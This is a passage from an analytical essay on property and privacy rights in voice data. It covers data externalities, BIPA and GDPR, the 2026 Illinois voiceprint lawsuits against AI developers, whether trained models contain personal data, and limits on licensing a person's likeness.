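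Litman also thought that property in facts would conflict with free speech, since an owner of facts could stop other people from repeating them. That is a serious problem for names, addresses and life stories, but it seems smaller for voices, because a person can report what the narrator said without copying the narrator's voice.

### Privacy that people can sell

Other critics object to trade in personal data even when both sides are well informed and the price is fair. Samuelson reports the view that if privacy is a civil liberty, selling it makes no more sense than selling a vote. She attributes Europe's attachment to this view partly to the Nazis' use of public and private records to find Jews and seize their property.

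Cohen's *Examined Lives* (2000) developed the objection into an account of what privacy is for. People need some freedom from monitoring, scrutiny and categorisation to form their own views and habits. People under constant observation will tend towards safe choices even if nobody forces them. In her view, the usual arguments about data are framed in terms of liberty but end up treating people as objects of choices and trades made by others. Fair payment does not solve this, because people who sell their data are observed just as much as people whose data a company takes.

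The law professor William Simon argues in the *Boston Review* that this school of argument makes almost any social influence sound sinister. What others will think affects everyone's choices, and he regards some of that pressure as harmless or even good. Cohen later moved partway towards his view. She described her earlier article as still working within an "autonomy" framing and put more weight on how much other people shape the self, but she did not conclude that this makes surveillance harmless.

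For faces and voices, the strength of Cohen's argument against property in personal data depends largely on how the recording was made. A professional narrator records for strangers to hear, and selling the result is clearly an exercise of autonomy. The argument is far stronger for customer service calls, smart speakers and cameras in shops, where people would have to behave as if every remark might be sold. It also applies to consent rules, since an employee who signs a BIPA release for fingerprint scans to keep a job is no freer from scrutiny than one who sold the scan for a dollar.

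### Other people's data

These objections all concern the person who sells the data, whereas *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) considers the effects on other people. Viljoen imagines a company that trains software to recognise gang tattoos. Adam, who regrets his past in a gang, willingly uploads and labels pictures of his tattoos, hoping to help the police. The police then use the software to stop Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam got what he wanted on terms he accepted, but Ben bears the consequences of a transaction he took no part in.

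Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the one between Adam and Ben horizontal. Companies collect data largely for horizontal relations, because what they learn from some people lets them predict or influence others who share a feature with them. A right held by Adam cannot represent Ben's interest, and giving Ben a property right in his own picture would not help, because the company never used that picture.

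She directs this argument against both sides of the dispute. Her "propertarian" group includes Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate whose Data Dividend Project pressed Facebook and Google to pay users. Her "dignitarian" group sees data as an extension of the self and wants individuals to have stronger rights over it. Neither group's approach gives Ben a say. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are acceptable, weighing the interests of the people those uses affect as well as the people the data describes.

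The harm also falls unevenly. In another of Viljoen's examples, Alice installs a doorbell camera that shares footage with the police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, both walk past it, but Cara faces a greater risk of violence if somebody reports her. Viljoen thinks that calling the neighbours' exposure a side effect of Alice's purchase, as an economist might, misses the way the data reproduce an existing inequality. Viljoen also thinks "side effect" is the wrong description, because companies want the data to make predictions about other people.

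Her remedy is less persuasive than her diagnosis. It is hard to picture what institution would decide which voice recordings a company in San Francisco may use, and a majority could easily vote for Alice's doorbell. Economists have reached part of the same diagnosis in a different way.

### Why the price of data falls

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the externality that arises when one person's data reveal something about another. An externality is a deal's effect on someone outside it.

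A platform wants to predict one fact about each user, such as a taste or a habit. The model represents this fact as a number *X*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A user who sells their data gives the platform *X* plus random noise, also of variance 1. The information leaked about a user is the fall in the platform's mean squared error in predicting their *X*. It is 0 if the platform has learned nothing and would be 1 if it knew *X* exactly. The platform gains 1 for each unit of information leaked about any user, and a user loses *v* for each unit leaked about them.

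The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays each seller just enough to cover the extra leak that their own sale causes. If other people's sales have already leaked an amount *L* about the seller, the price is

*p* = *v* (1 − *L*)² / (2 − *L*).

Suppose two users, Maria and Tom, both value privacy at *v*, and their data have a correlation of 0.9. If only Tom sells, the leak about Maria is half the squared correlation, or 0.405. The formula then gives a price for Maria's data of *v* × 0.354 / 1.595, or about 0.22*v*.

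| Who sells | Leaked about Maria | Leaked about Tom | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | None |
| Maria only | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50*v* to Maria |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.22*v* to each |

The platform pays less for both sets of data (0.44*v*) than for Maria's alone (0.50*v*), because each person has less left to protect once the other has sold.

Suppose *v* is 2, so that Tom and Maria each lose twice as much from a leak as the platform gains, and a sale would leave the three of them worse off overall. The platform offers each of them 0.44. If Tom accepts, Maria loses 0.81 even if she refuses. If she sells, she loses 1.25 in privacy and receives 0.44, for the same net loss, so she may as well sell. Both end up 0.81 worse off than if the platform had never made an offer. The platform pays 0.89 in total for information worth 1.25 to it. An observer who saw them sell at that price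 might conclude that they cared little about privacy.

Suppose instead that Maria's *v* is 0.5 and Tom's is 4. The platform buys Maria's data for 0.25. Tom refuses to sell because he would want more for his data than they are worth to the platform. He receives nothing and still loses 1.62 because of what Maria's data reveal about him, more than the 0.91 the platform gains from buying her data.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person's data would solve it, but they concede this is impractical. They propose an intermediary that would remove whatever correlates with other people from each user's data before passing the data on.

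The result depends on some people valuing privacy highly. If everyone's *v* is below 1, the sales are worth making, although the platform keeps most of the gain. The result also depends on the model's assumption that the platform can steer users into selling. At the prices in the first example, Maria and Tom would each be content to refuse if they expected the other to refuse. This is the best argument for Lanier and Weyl's data unions, because neither would lose anything if they could hold each other to a refusal.

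### The voices of people who refuse

A voice model learns from the sellers' recordings how voices vary in general, and then needs a few seconds of Tom's voice to imitate him. The platform in the example, by contrast, can work out Tom's tastes from Maria's data. Somebody can probably find a few seconds of speech from anyone who has left a voicemail greeting or appeared in an online video.

The retraining experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the best measure of what a speaker achieves by refusing to allow training on their voice. Leaving a speaker out of the training data removed only about 4% of the clone's resemblance to them, not counting the resemblance any two strangers share. The figure might be larger for a narrator with 40 hours of recordings, since the speakers in the experiment contributed far less. Still, once enough other people have sold their data, a developer has very little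 reason to pay a reluctant narrator for training or to mind losing them.

In 2000, Lessig and his critics disagreed about whether people would hold out for a good price, but both sides assumed that holding out would deny a company something. In voice cloning, holding out mostly does not deny the company anything. An individual's objection or erasure request under data protection law has the same weakness, as Viljoen would expect.

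A recent method from Kim and colleagues for blocking voice imitation needs recordings of the speakers it protects. People who refuse to sell their recordings must therefore hand them over for the refusal to have any effect, whereas owners can usually refuse a sale by keeping what they own. Lee, Shin and Lee's recent alternative works while the model is running, but no property right in training data would oblige whoever runs the model to use that method.

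Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog applied the older privacy arguments to generative AI in *The Great Scrape* (2025). They argue that scraping conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent and limits on reuse, and that data are not free to take just because they are public. The scraping they describe is very different from Litman's example of a shopper clicking a button. A developer that copies millions of hours of speech from the web would face a huge task in bargaining with each speaker, even through software, over sums like $400.

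The externality argument does not apply in the same way to ownership of a voice or likeness. Maria's sale lowers the value of Tom's training recordings, but a company that wants to clone Tom's recognisable voice for an advertisement still needs a licence from him, however many other people have sold theirs. A right over the output therefore keeps its value even when a right over the data has lost most of its value.

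It does not protect Tom's income, though. A publisher that wants a pleasant voice for an audiobook can use a synthetic one based on a willing seller, and Tom has no claim over a voice that sounds like somebody else. A strike can work when a studio needs particular actors, but the developer of a general voice model can switch to podcasts, lectures or speech from another country. A data union would therefore need almost everyone to join, though it might do better in a language with few recorded speakers.

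### Property with conditions

Schwartz (2004), in *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, accepted much of the critics' case and looked for a kind of property that could survive it. Paul Schwartz, an American law professor, had criticised Lessig's scheme earlier. He built his model from five elements:

1. limits on transfer, so that a buyer may use the data for the agreed purpose but needs fresh permission to pass them on or use them for something else;
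2. default rules that force companies to disclose the terms of the trade;
3. a right of exit, so that people can leave a bargain they regret;
4. damages fixed in advance, because actual losses are hard to prove;
5. institutions to police the market.

The limits would still apply after the data was sold. If the narrator licensed a clone to an audiobook publisher, the publisher could not sell it to an advertising agency without asking the narrator, and an agency that bought it anyway would be bound by the same terms even though it had never dealt with the narrator. This meets Samuelson's objection about resale. It meets Litman's only in part, since silence would no longer count as agreement but companies could still refuse service to anyone who said no. It does little to meet Cohen's, because people could still sell their data, and it does nothing for Ben or Tom.

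Schwartz's five elements are a useful yardstick for existing laws, neither of which describes itself as a property law.

| Element | GDPR | BIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on transfer | Limits on reuse apply to every company that processes the data | No sale or profit, even with consent; disclosure usually needs consent |
| Forced disclosure | Purposes and sources | Written notice and a signed release, in advance |
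| Exit | Consent can be withdrawn; a qualified right to object | None, though the company must eventually destroy the data |
| Fixed damages | None; compensation for harm | $1,000 or $5,000 |
| Institutions | National regulators | None; people have to sue |

A legislature that combined the two columns would have most of Schwartz's model, except for letting people sell their data. BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric identifiers is stricter than anything he proposed.

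Jacob Victor made a similar comparison in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2013, while the GDPR was still a draft. He considered the draft already close to a property regime because it gave individuals the initial entitlement to their data, so companies had to obtain consent. Its restrictions also still applied when data passed to third parties, and its penalties were large enough to deter companies from breaking the rules and simply paying the fine.

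His reading fits a narrator who hires a company to make a clone and can later withdraw consent, but not a narrator whose recordings a developer has scraped, because the developer can rely on legitimate interests to start without asking. The Council's AI article would make his reading fit the scraping case even less well.

Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar in the Netherlands, has argued since 2011 that European law leaves room for property in personal data. She says human rights law does not forbid it, and property rights need not allow people to sell everything. She sees property as useful because an owner's right binds everyone, even when data pass through so many companies that nobody can tell who is responsible. In 2015 she added that when data have no legal owner, whoever has the servers and the technical means to exclude others controls them in practice. She argues that refusing to create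 property rights for individuals therefore leaves companies as the de facto owners.

That describes commercial voice services well. ElevenLabs decides who can use the models on its servers, and the people whose speech helped train a commercial model generally have no such power. It describes ZONOS3-Mini less well, since anyone can download the model and nobody can exclude others from using it. It is also unclear how much a property right would add in Europe, where the GDPR already binds every company in the chain that processes the data. The main thing missing is the power to refuse before processing starts. BIPA gives people that power over their voiceprints without making the voiceprints property.

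## Whether the rights reach training data and trained models

BIPA's power to refuse helps a narrator whose recordings are already in a training set only if the developer took a voiceprint from them. Whether training does that is now the central question in a group of lawsuits in Chicago. An ownership right usually applies only when somebody publishes a recognisable imitation, whereas the GDPR applies once a developer copies a recording and BIPA once it takes a voiceprint. If a model is trained on a narrator's voice but never produces anything recognisable, the narrator probably has to rely on data protection.

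### Nine companies in Chicago

In May 2026 seven journalists and audiobook narrators from Illinois sued most of the large companies that make voice AI. Common Dreams, a news site, lists the defendants as Adobe, Google and its parent Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. One plaintiff, Carol Marin, worked in Chicago broadcasting for five decades, and another, Yohance Lacour, won a Pulitzer Prize for a podcast. A third, Lindsey Dorcus, has recorded more than 200 audiobooks in a home studio in Chicago. Her situation closely resembles that of the Illinois narrator in the earlier example.

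The plaintiffs say the companies trained on their publicly available recordings without telling them. Capitol News Illinois quotes their complaint against Amazon: "None of them was asked. None of them consented."

The suit against Google starts from the company's disclosure in October 2024 that the model behind NotebookLM's podcasts had learned from "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data". Google did not name a source. The plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy & Loevy, filed the *Complaint* (2026) on 11 May. In it, the plaintiffs concede that only Google has the records of what the training data contained. They infer that it included their recordings, because developers want long, clean recordings of one speaker, and theirs were easy to find online under their names.

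The plaintiffs then have to explain how training takes a voiceprint. Google's researchers have described a system called SoundStream that compresses sound into a sequence of codes, or acoustic tokens, which they wrote capture details such as "speaker characteristics or recording conditions". A model's parameters change as it learns to predict these tokens. The plaintiffs argue that both the tokens and the parameters contain voiceprints, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing".

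The plaintiffs also point to Chirp 3, Google's voice-cloning service, which turns ten seconds of speech into a string of text called a voice cloning key. The key is their best example of a voiceprint, since Google can reproduce the voice from it. But Google makes the key from a clip the customer supplies. The key therefore shows that Google can measure a voice closely enough to copy it, but not whether Google did this to Marin's voice.

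Before it makes a key, Google requires the speaker to record a statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice". The plaintiffs argue this proves that Google knew it needed consent and asked only the people it could not avoid asking. They make the same argument against ElevenLabs in Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), because the company asks living celebrities such as Michael Caine to approve each commercial use of their voices. Two voice actors had already sued ElevenLabs in 2024, saying it made its stock voices "Bella" and "Adam" from their audiobooks. That case settled confidentially a year later without a ruling.

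### Two claims on the same facts

The plaintiffs sued Google for the same conduct under both BIPA and the Illinois Right of Publicity Act, the state's ownership statute, so their claims allow a nearly controlled comparison of the two approaches.

| | BIPA | Illinois Right of Publicity Act |
|---|---|---|
| What Google allegedly took | A voiceprint from each recording | The voice, as part of the person's identity |
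| When the wrong happens | During training, before any product exists | When Google uses the identity commercially or distributes a replica |
| What the plaintiffs must show | The data could identify them | An ordinary listener would recognise them |
| Google's main answer | Training never isolated anyone's voice | Nobody has pointed to an output that sounds like a plaintiff |
| Fixed damages | $1,000 or $5,000 | $1,000 |

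Google has answered both claims most fully in a different lawsuit, which Sam Kogon and other independent musicians filed in March 2026 over Lyria 3, Google's music generator. They sued under the same two statutes, with the same lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that independent musicians have brought similar suits against the music generator Suno and Uncharted Labs, which makes its rival Udio.

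Google (2026) argues that a voiceprint under BIPA is a measurement that can identify one speaker, like a fingerprint, citing *Black's Law Dictionary* and a 2017 opinion of the Illinois attorney general. It says that, by the musicians' own account, the training software anonymised the recordings, cut them into pieces and mixed them together, and that the musicians identify no step at which it isolated one singer's voice. Judge Sunil Harjani, who has the case, accepted similar reasoning in 2024, when he dismissed a claim that X had scanned faces by computing a code for each uploaded photograph. He held that computing a code for a whole picture need not involve measuring the face in it.

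Google adds that it released a related music model, Magenta RealTime, for anyone to download, and that the musicians have not found a voiceprint among its 800 million parameters. This argument has limited force because Google's documentation mentions only that the model can produce "some vocal sounds and effects" with specific prompting, which makes it a poor model to search for a singer's voiceprint. There is also no agreed method for finding a voiceprint in a parameter file.

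The publicity claim faces more obstacles. Google cites a 2022 ruling by the federal appeals court for Illinois against a subscriber whose details a magazine publisher had sold as part of a list. She lost because the publisher had not used her identity to advertise anything. On that reading, training a model on someone's voice is not a use of their identity under the Act. The Act also exempts many musical, film and audio works.

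Illinois added protection against digital replicas in 2025, but it applies only if a reasonable person would believe the voice is the individual's, the distributor knows that the replica is unauthorised, and the recording reaches the general public. Google says that Lyria sends each song only to the user who asked for it. If judges accept that argument, a service could clone voices for any number of customers without distributing a clone to the public. The journalists can respond that the Act also covers anyone who "materially contributes to" distribution, but they would still have to find a replica.

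Federal copyright law can also displace ownership claims. David Greene's claims against Google avoided this problem because they concerned the output. But in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), Judge Breyer noted that if Greene argued that the copying was itself unfair competition, copyright law would displace that part of the claim. The more an ownership claim concerns training rather than output, the more it resembles a copyright claim, and a narrator's copyright claim usually belongs to the publisher.

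Google makes the same argument against the BIPA claim. It should be less persuasive there, because measuring a person's voice without written notice is a different wrong from copying a recording. Google's argument relies heavily on the licence that the musicians gave YouTube when they uploaded their songs. The journalists gave no such licence for many of the recordings at issue, because other people uploaded them. A podcast host who accepts YouTube's terms probably cannot sign a BIPA release on a guest's behalf.

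Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the journalists' suits at the end of July 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google told Judge April Perry that it trains on licensed YouTube content, and Meta told Judge Steven Seeger that nothing supports the claim that it used the plaintiffs' recordings. Neither judge had ruled when the compliance firm Kaamel reviewed the cases in *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*.

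The companies' best argument is about proof, and it applies to any law that regulates training. The plaintiffs need a lawsuit to get the companies' records, but the judges may dismiss the lawsuit because the plaintiffs lack the facts in those records. If the judges do so, BIPA's collection rules will be very hard to enforce against a developer that keeps its sources secret. Under the GDPR, a regulator can demand such records directly.

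If the suits proceed, damages could reach billions of dollars. The proposed class against Google includes interviewees and people who phoned in to radio programmes, and the plaintiffs estimate that it has hundreds of thousands of members. If 200,000 people each recovered $1,000 for a single negligent violation, Google would owe $200 million. If they each recovered $5,000 under each of the five subsections, as the plaintiffs hope, it would owe $5 billion. To find the members of the class, the plaintiffs suggest running speaker-identification software over Google's training data, which would mean making a voiceprint of everyone in it.

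### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

The most developed ruling on this question comes from a 2023 suit against Meta by Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois. She alleged that Meta had taken her voiceprint when she used the audio functions of Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings of her and had never used them to identify anyone.

Judge Susan Illston refused to dismiss Delgado's case against Meta in 2024. Courthouse News reports her view that Delgado only had to allege that collecting the data "made defendant capable of determining" users' identities. In May 2026 she denied Meta summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she unsealed the decision in June.

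*The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes the core of Illston's reasoning, that "BIPA applies if it could" identify the speaker. Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and software that estimates which records belong to the same person. Meta argued that a voiceprint requires enrolment, as when a bank asks a customer to repeat a phrase and stores the result. Illston disagreed because a company can attach a name to a voice in other ways. She declined to say exactly when a "mere voice recording" becomes a voiceprint.

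The federal appeals court for California set a limit on the phrase "if it could" in *Zellmer v. Meta* in 2024. Facebook's software had turned faces in uploaded photographs, including those of people without accounts, into strings of numbers called face signatures. The court found that nobody could identify a person from a face signature, so BIPA did not cover it. In an earlier order in Delgado's case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that the *Zellmer* court ruled this way only after examining in detail how Meta made and stored the signatures.

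Meta asked in June for permission to appeal immediately. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) describes the question as whether a recording is a voiceprint because its holder could convert it into other data that, combined with further data, would identify the speaker. Framed that way, Meta has a strong case. Anyone can download software that measures voices, so if that were enough, every voicemail in Illinois would be a voiceprint. The legislators who listed voiceprints in the Act presumably meant something narrower than recordings.

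But Illston may not have decided that. Kaamel describes the dispute she left for trial as whether Meta had *processed* Delgado's voice in a way that could identify her, which is a much narrower test. The sensible rule is probably that the law applies when someone has taken measurements from a recording and those measurements could identify the speaker, whatever their purpose. This would exclude ordinary recordings but still cover a company that measures voices and promises not to identify the speakers.

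Other judges have come close to this. In 2022 a federal judge in Chicago let a claim proceed against McDonald's over a drive-through voice assistant. He thought that pitch or accent alone could not identify anyone, but the plaintiff had alleged that the system measured customers' voices and used the results to recognise repeat visitors. An Illinois state court went further in a case about Apple's Siri. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026), the judge allowed Siri users to sue as a class because they had plausibly alleged that its speech recognition turns every utterance into numbers that could identify the speaker, even though Apple's purpose was to work out the words.

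A voice model involves several kinds of data, and they fare differently under that rule.

| Data | Does it measure one speaker? | Could it identify them? |
|---|---|---|
| The recording itself | No | Only after further processing |
| An embedding made to sort recordings by speaker | Yes | Yes, by comparison with another recording |
| Acoustic tokens | Partly, mixed with words and noise | Probably, once somebody turns them back into sound |
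| Model parameters | No, all speakers share them | Only if the model has memorised something |
| An embedding or key made from a user's clip | Yes | Yes |

The journalists' claim should be strongest on the second row, although their complaint is much more about the third and fourth. Zyphra's software measured voices throughout its collection to sort them. A developer that did the same with Dorcus's audiobooks would have had measurements of her voice alongside files that carried her name, an obvious counterpart to Delgado's evidence about linked accounts. Only Google's records can show whether it prepared its data this way.

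Speaker embeddings are good candidates for voiceprints because engineers usually train the encoder that produces them to tell people apart. In 2019, Raj and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a widely used kind of embedding and found that it also retained traces of the recording channel and even of the words spoken, which aren't needed to tell speakers apart. An embedding is therefore an imperfect summary of a voice, but it can still single someone out.

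The fourth row matters for anyone who publishes a model. The journalists argue that Google breaks BIPA's security rule because it has publicly released the parameters of some of its audio models. If parameters were voiceprints, Zyphra would have disclosed the voiceprints of everyone in its collection to anyone who downloaded the file. A judge who saw that consequence would want good evidence that the parameters contained a particular speaker's voice.

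A person's agreement with the developer can also decide the case. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California threw out another voiceprint suit against Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to the use of his data when he opened an account. The journalists have an advantage here, since people who never dealt with the developer have not agreed to its use of their data.

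### Whether a trained model contains personal data

In Europe, the same argument is about whether a trained model contains personal data. Nobody seriously disputes that a developer processes personal data when it trains on the Dublin narrator's recordings. If the finished model also contains personal data, the GDPR applies to everyone who runs it, and the narrator can ask for erasure. If it does not, the narrator's rights end when training ends, except over what users put into the model and what it produces.

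Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view of large language models in a discussion paper of July 2024. These models break text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and store numerical relations between them. The authority argued that these relations do not refer to any individual in the way that an IP address or a customer number does. It concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, so people cannot demand access to the model itself or erasure from it, though they can make such requests about its inputs and outputs. The authority added that a developer's unlawful training of a model does not make it unlawful for somebody else to use it.

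The EDPB disagreed in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, considering all the means someone might reasonably use, that anybody could extract training data about a person from the model or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and the developer must be able to document its claim that the model is anonymous.

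The EDPB also says that a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic them cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to provide information about that person. ElevenLabs's professional clones, which change a model's parameters to suit one speaker, fit this description well. The speaker can therefore exercise GDPR rights over the clone as well as the recordings.

A general model such as ZONOS3-Mini is a harder case. It has about 100 bytes of parameters for each hour of training speech, or roughly 4 kilobytes for the narrator's 40 hours. That would hold about a quarter of a second of ordinary MP3 sound, so the model cannot have kept most of the recordings. But 4 kilobytes would also hold ten of the model's embeddings, each of which consists of 192 numbers and takes up less than 400 bytes at ordinary precision. The model's size therefore does not rule out that it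 has stored a description of the narrator's voice.

The model's ability to imitate the narrator does not show this either, because the retrained model in Kim and colleagues' experiment could still imitate speakers left out of its training data. A more revealing experiment for the EDPB's test would be to check whether the model can produce the narrator's voice without a clip, perhaps from their name or the opening words of one of their books. If it cannot, a regulator could reasonably treat the model as anonymous for the narrator, who would be left with claims over the training and over each clone.

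The EDPB partly agrees with Hamburg about unlawfully trained models. If the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use. If the model still contains personal data, a company that adopts it should check how the developer trained it, and a regulator can even order the developer to erase the model.

Court rulings since then have not resolved the disagreement. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. It found that Meta could probably rely on legitimate interests, but that finding concerns the training, not the contents of the model. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may be personal data for an organisation that can reverse the pseudonyms but not for a recipient that cannot. That ruling slightly supports Hamburg's position. The same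 model parameters might count as personal data for the developer, which has the training recordings to compare them with, but not for a hobbyist who downloads them.

Two copyright rulings from November 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model contains its training data. England's High Court held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, is not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its parameters do not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts reproduced them almost word for word. The rulings differ mainly because the Munich judges had outputs to compare with the originals. A narrator would need the same kind of evidence.

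### Making a model unable to imitate someone

A narrator who wins any of these arguments may ask for erasure, but that does little to prevent cloning. Kim and colleagues instead changed the model's behaviour through further training, which left clones of their ten speakers no closer to the originals than a stranger's voice. They kept the original model as a teacher and gave it text with no voice clip, so that it spoke in a random voice. They then trained a copy to match that output whenever the clip came from one of the ten speakers, and to behave normally with everyone else. Using random voices helps hide who has opted out, because a single replacement voice would reveal it to any user.

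However, the method may not work as cleanly for the hundreds of thousands of people in the proposed class against Google as it did for ten. Each added person gives the model another exception to learn and another chance to mistake a similar-sounding stranger for someone on the list.

Lee, Shin and Lee's method suppresses a speaker's features while the model generates speech, so it needs no further training. It preserves other qualities, such as emotion, and also works for people who were never in the training data. That makes it much more useful than erasure, since most people a fraudster might clone are not in that data.

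Under both methods, the developer can block a voice only if it can recognise that voice, so it has to keep something that represents each person who opted out. In Illinois that looks like a voiceprint, and the developer would need a written release from each of them. Under the GDPR, the purpose would now be to identify someone, which probably triggers the special protection that ordinary cloning does not. A person who asks for protection will presumably agree, so this is a matter of careful drafting, but the need for consent means that a company cannot protect people who do not ask.

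Someone who has downloaded a model's parameters can skip the suppression step or train the model again on the person's recordings. These remedies therefore suit a company such as ElevenLabs, which keeps its models on its own servers and can check every request.

### Orders to delete models

American regulators have been ordering companies to delete models for several years. The best-known case involves Everalbum, a California company that ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition software, which it sold to businesses. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Everalbum misled people about when it would scan their faces and kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts.

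The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photographs of customers who had left, the face embeddings of people who had not expressly consented, and every facial recognition model it had developed with customers' photographs. The company paid no fine. The FTC took the position that a business should not keep the benefit of data it obtained by deception, even after deleting the data.

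The agency has since used the remedy for other kinds of data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with information collected unlawfully from children, and to pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images of its shoppers and the models derived from them, and accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance. Earlier that year, in the order closest to voice AI, Amazon paid $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and had undermined parents' requests to delete them. It also accepted a ban on creating or improving its products with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

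These orders show that deleting a model is a practical remedy, at least when one company holds every copy. They are less useful as precedents for the journalists. All were settlements, so no judge had to decide whether a model contains anyone's data. Most also involved businesses that had dealt with the people affected and broken a promise or a specific rule. The FTC could bring that kind of case against a company like Lovo, whose anonymous buyers gave Lehrman and Sage assurances about their recordings. But a developer that scrapes audiobooks has usually promised the narrators nothing, so the agency would have to argue that the scraping was unfair. It would need to prove a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

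The journalists have asked for a similar order requiring Google to destroy its voice models or retrain them without the class's recordings. Such an order would cost Google a great deal, and the prospect of it would strengthen the plaintiffs' bargaining position in any settlement. It would stop Google from earning money with models built on the journalists' work, which is a large part of their complaint, but it would do little to prevent anyone from cloning Marin's voice.

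## Whether a person keeps control after signing

The journalists suing Google base most of their case on never having agreed to anything. But performers usually sign something, such as a release on a film set or a contract with a record label. Property rights let a person sign away control for years, and in some American states permanently, because owners can normally sell what they own. Data protection law limits what people can agree to, and sometimes lets them withdraw their agreement.

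### Owning someone else's identity

*The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (Rothman, 2012) distinguishes the identity-holder, the person with the face or voice, from the publicity-holder, who owns the legal right to it. Courts usually treat the two as one. If the musician Prince had assigned his right of publicity to Warner Brothers, the label could have stopped anyone, including Prince, from using his identity without its permission.

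Rothman also disputes Judge Frank's claim in the chewing gum case that ball players needed exclusive deals to earn anything from their pictures. Gum companies were already paying them, and the players were ignoring the exclusivity clauses. In her view, the ruling mainly gave Haelan a new power against both Topps and players who wanted to appear on a rival's cards.

Her examples of what can go wrong mostly involve people with little bargaining power. College athletes said they had to give up the commercial use of their images forever to play. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that parents who had signed releases for nude photographs of their children could not control later uses, even in pornography.

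Judges have sometimes refused to transfer publicity rights. O.J. Simpson owed $33.5 million after a civil court found him liable for two deaths, and the estate of one victim, Ronald Goldman, asked for Simpson's right of publicity as part payment. In 2006 a California judge refused, comparing such a transfer to involuntary servitude. The Goldman family did obtain the copyright in Simpson's book, and the estate should have won the right of publicity too if publicity rights were ordinary property.

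Rothman found few lawsuits by people against the buyers of their rights. That could mean the harm is rare, or that people who have signed away all their rights have few grounds to sue. Either way, cloning increases the potential harm, because a company that bought an actor's publicity right in 1990 still needed the actor to give a new performance, but may not need the actor now.

### Licences as a living

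SAG-AFTRA responds that performers need to license replicas because licensing is how they get paid. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, praised a 2025 deal on advertising work because it "puts rules and a price tag on digital replica use", according to SAG-AFTRA. An advertiser will also pay more for a face that no competitor can use. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) makes a similar case for Europe, where people already license their voices and images by contract. It argues that a right to object that has no recognised commercial side leaves courts without established standards for damages.

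Rothman does not oppose licences, and she points out that a person can be paid for an endorsement without assigning the right to anyone. The disagreement is about how long, broad and exclusive a licence can be before it amounts to a sale. She thinks an exclusive licence for many years gives the buyer much the same control as a sale would.

Denmark's draft law has brought this argument to Europe, where personality rights are not transferable. A Verfassungsblog post interprets the draft as potentially making voice and image transferable, and calls for safeguards at least as strong as an author's moral rights. In *Denmark Leads EU Push to Copyright Faces in Fight Against Deepfakes* (Fleck, 2025), the Brazilian lawyer Alice Lana warns that copyright "can turn our bodies into consumer goods".

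The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces performers' rights, has a more practical reason for using copyright law. Its head of enforcement told Fleck that platforms such as Meta and TikTok do not accept personality rights as a basis for removing content. That is a good reason to create a right that platforms recognise, but creating one does not require letting people sell it. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal in June, so Danish legislators may be able to explicitly bar transfer of the right.

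### The NO FAKES licence rules

The committee version of the U.S. Senate bill treats the replica right as property that a living person can license but not assign. Creditors cannot take it through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order, which would settle the Simpson question for replicas. A licence must also meet conditions that depend on who signs it.

| | Adult | Person under 18 | Performer under a union agreement that covers replicas |
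|---|---|---|---|
| Longest term | Ten years | Five years, ending at 18 | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Who signs | The adult in person | The minor or a representative | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Description of uses | "Reasonably specific" | "Reasonably specific" | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Court approval | No | Yes | Not under the bill |

The signature rule addresses a criticism that Rothman (2025) made of the previous year's version in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*. That version let an "authorized representative" sign for an adult, so a manager with an old, overreaching contract could have licensed a client's replica without telling them. The committee deleted this option for living adults.

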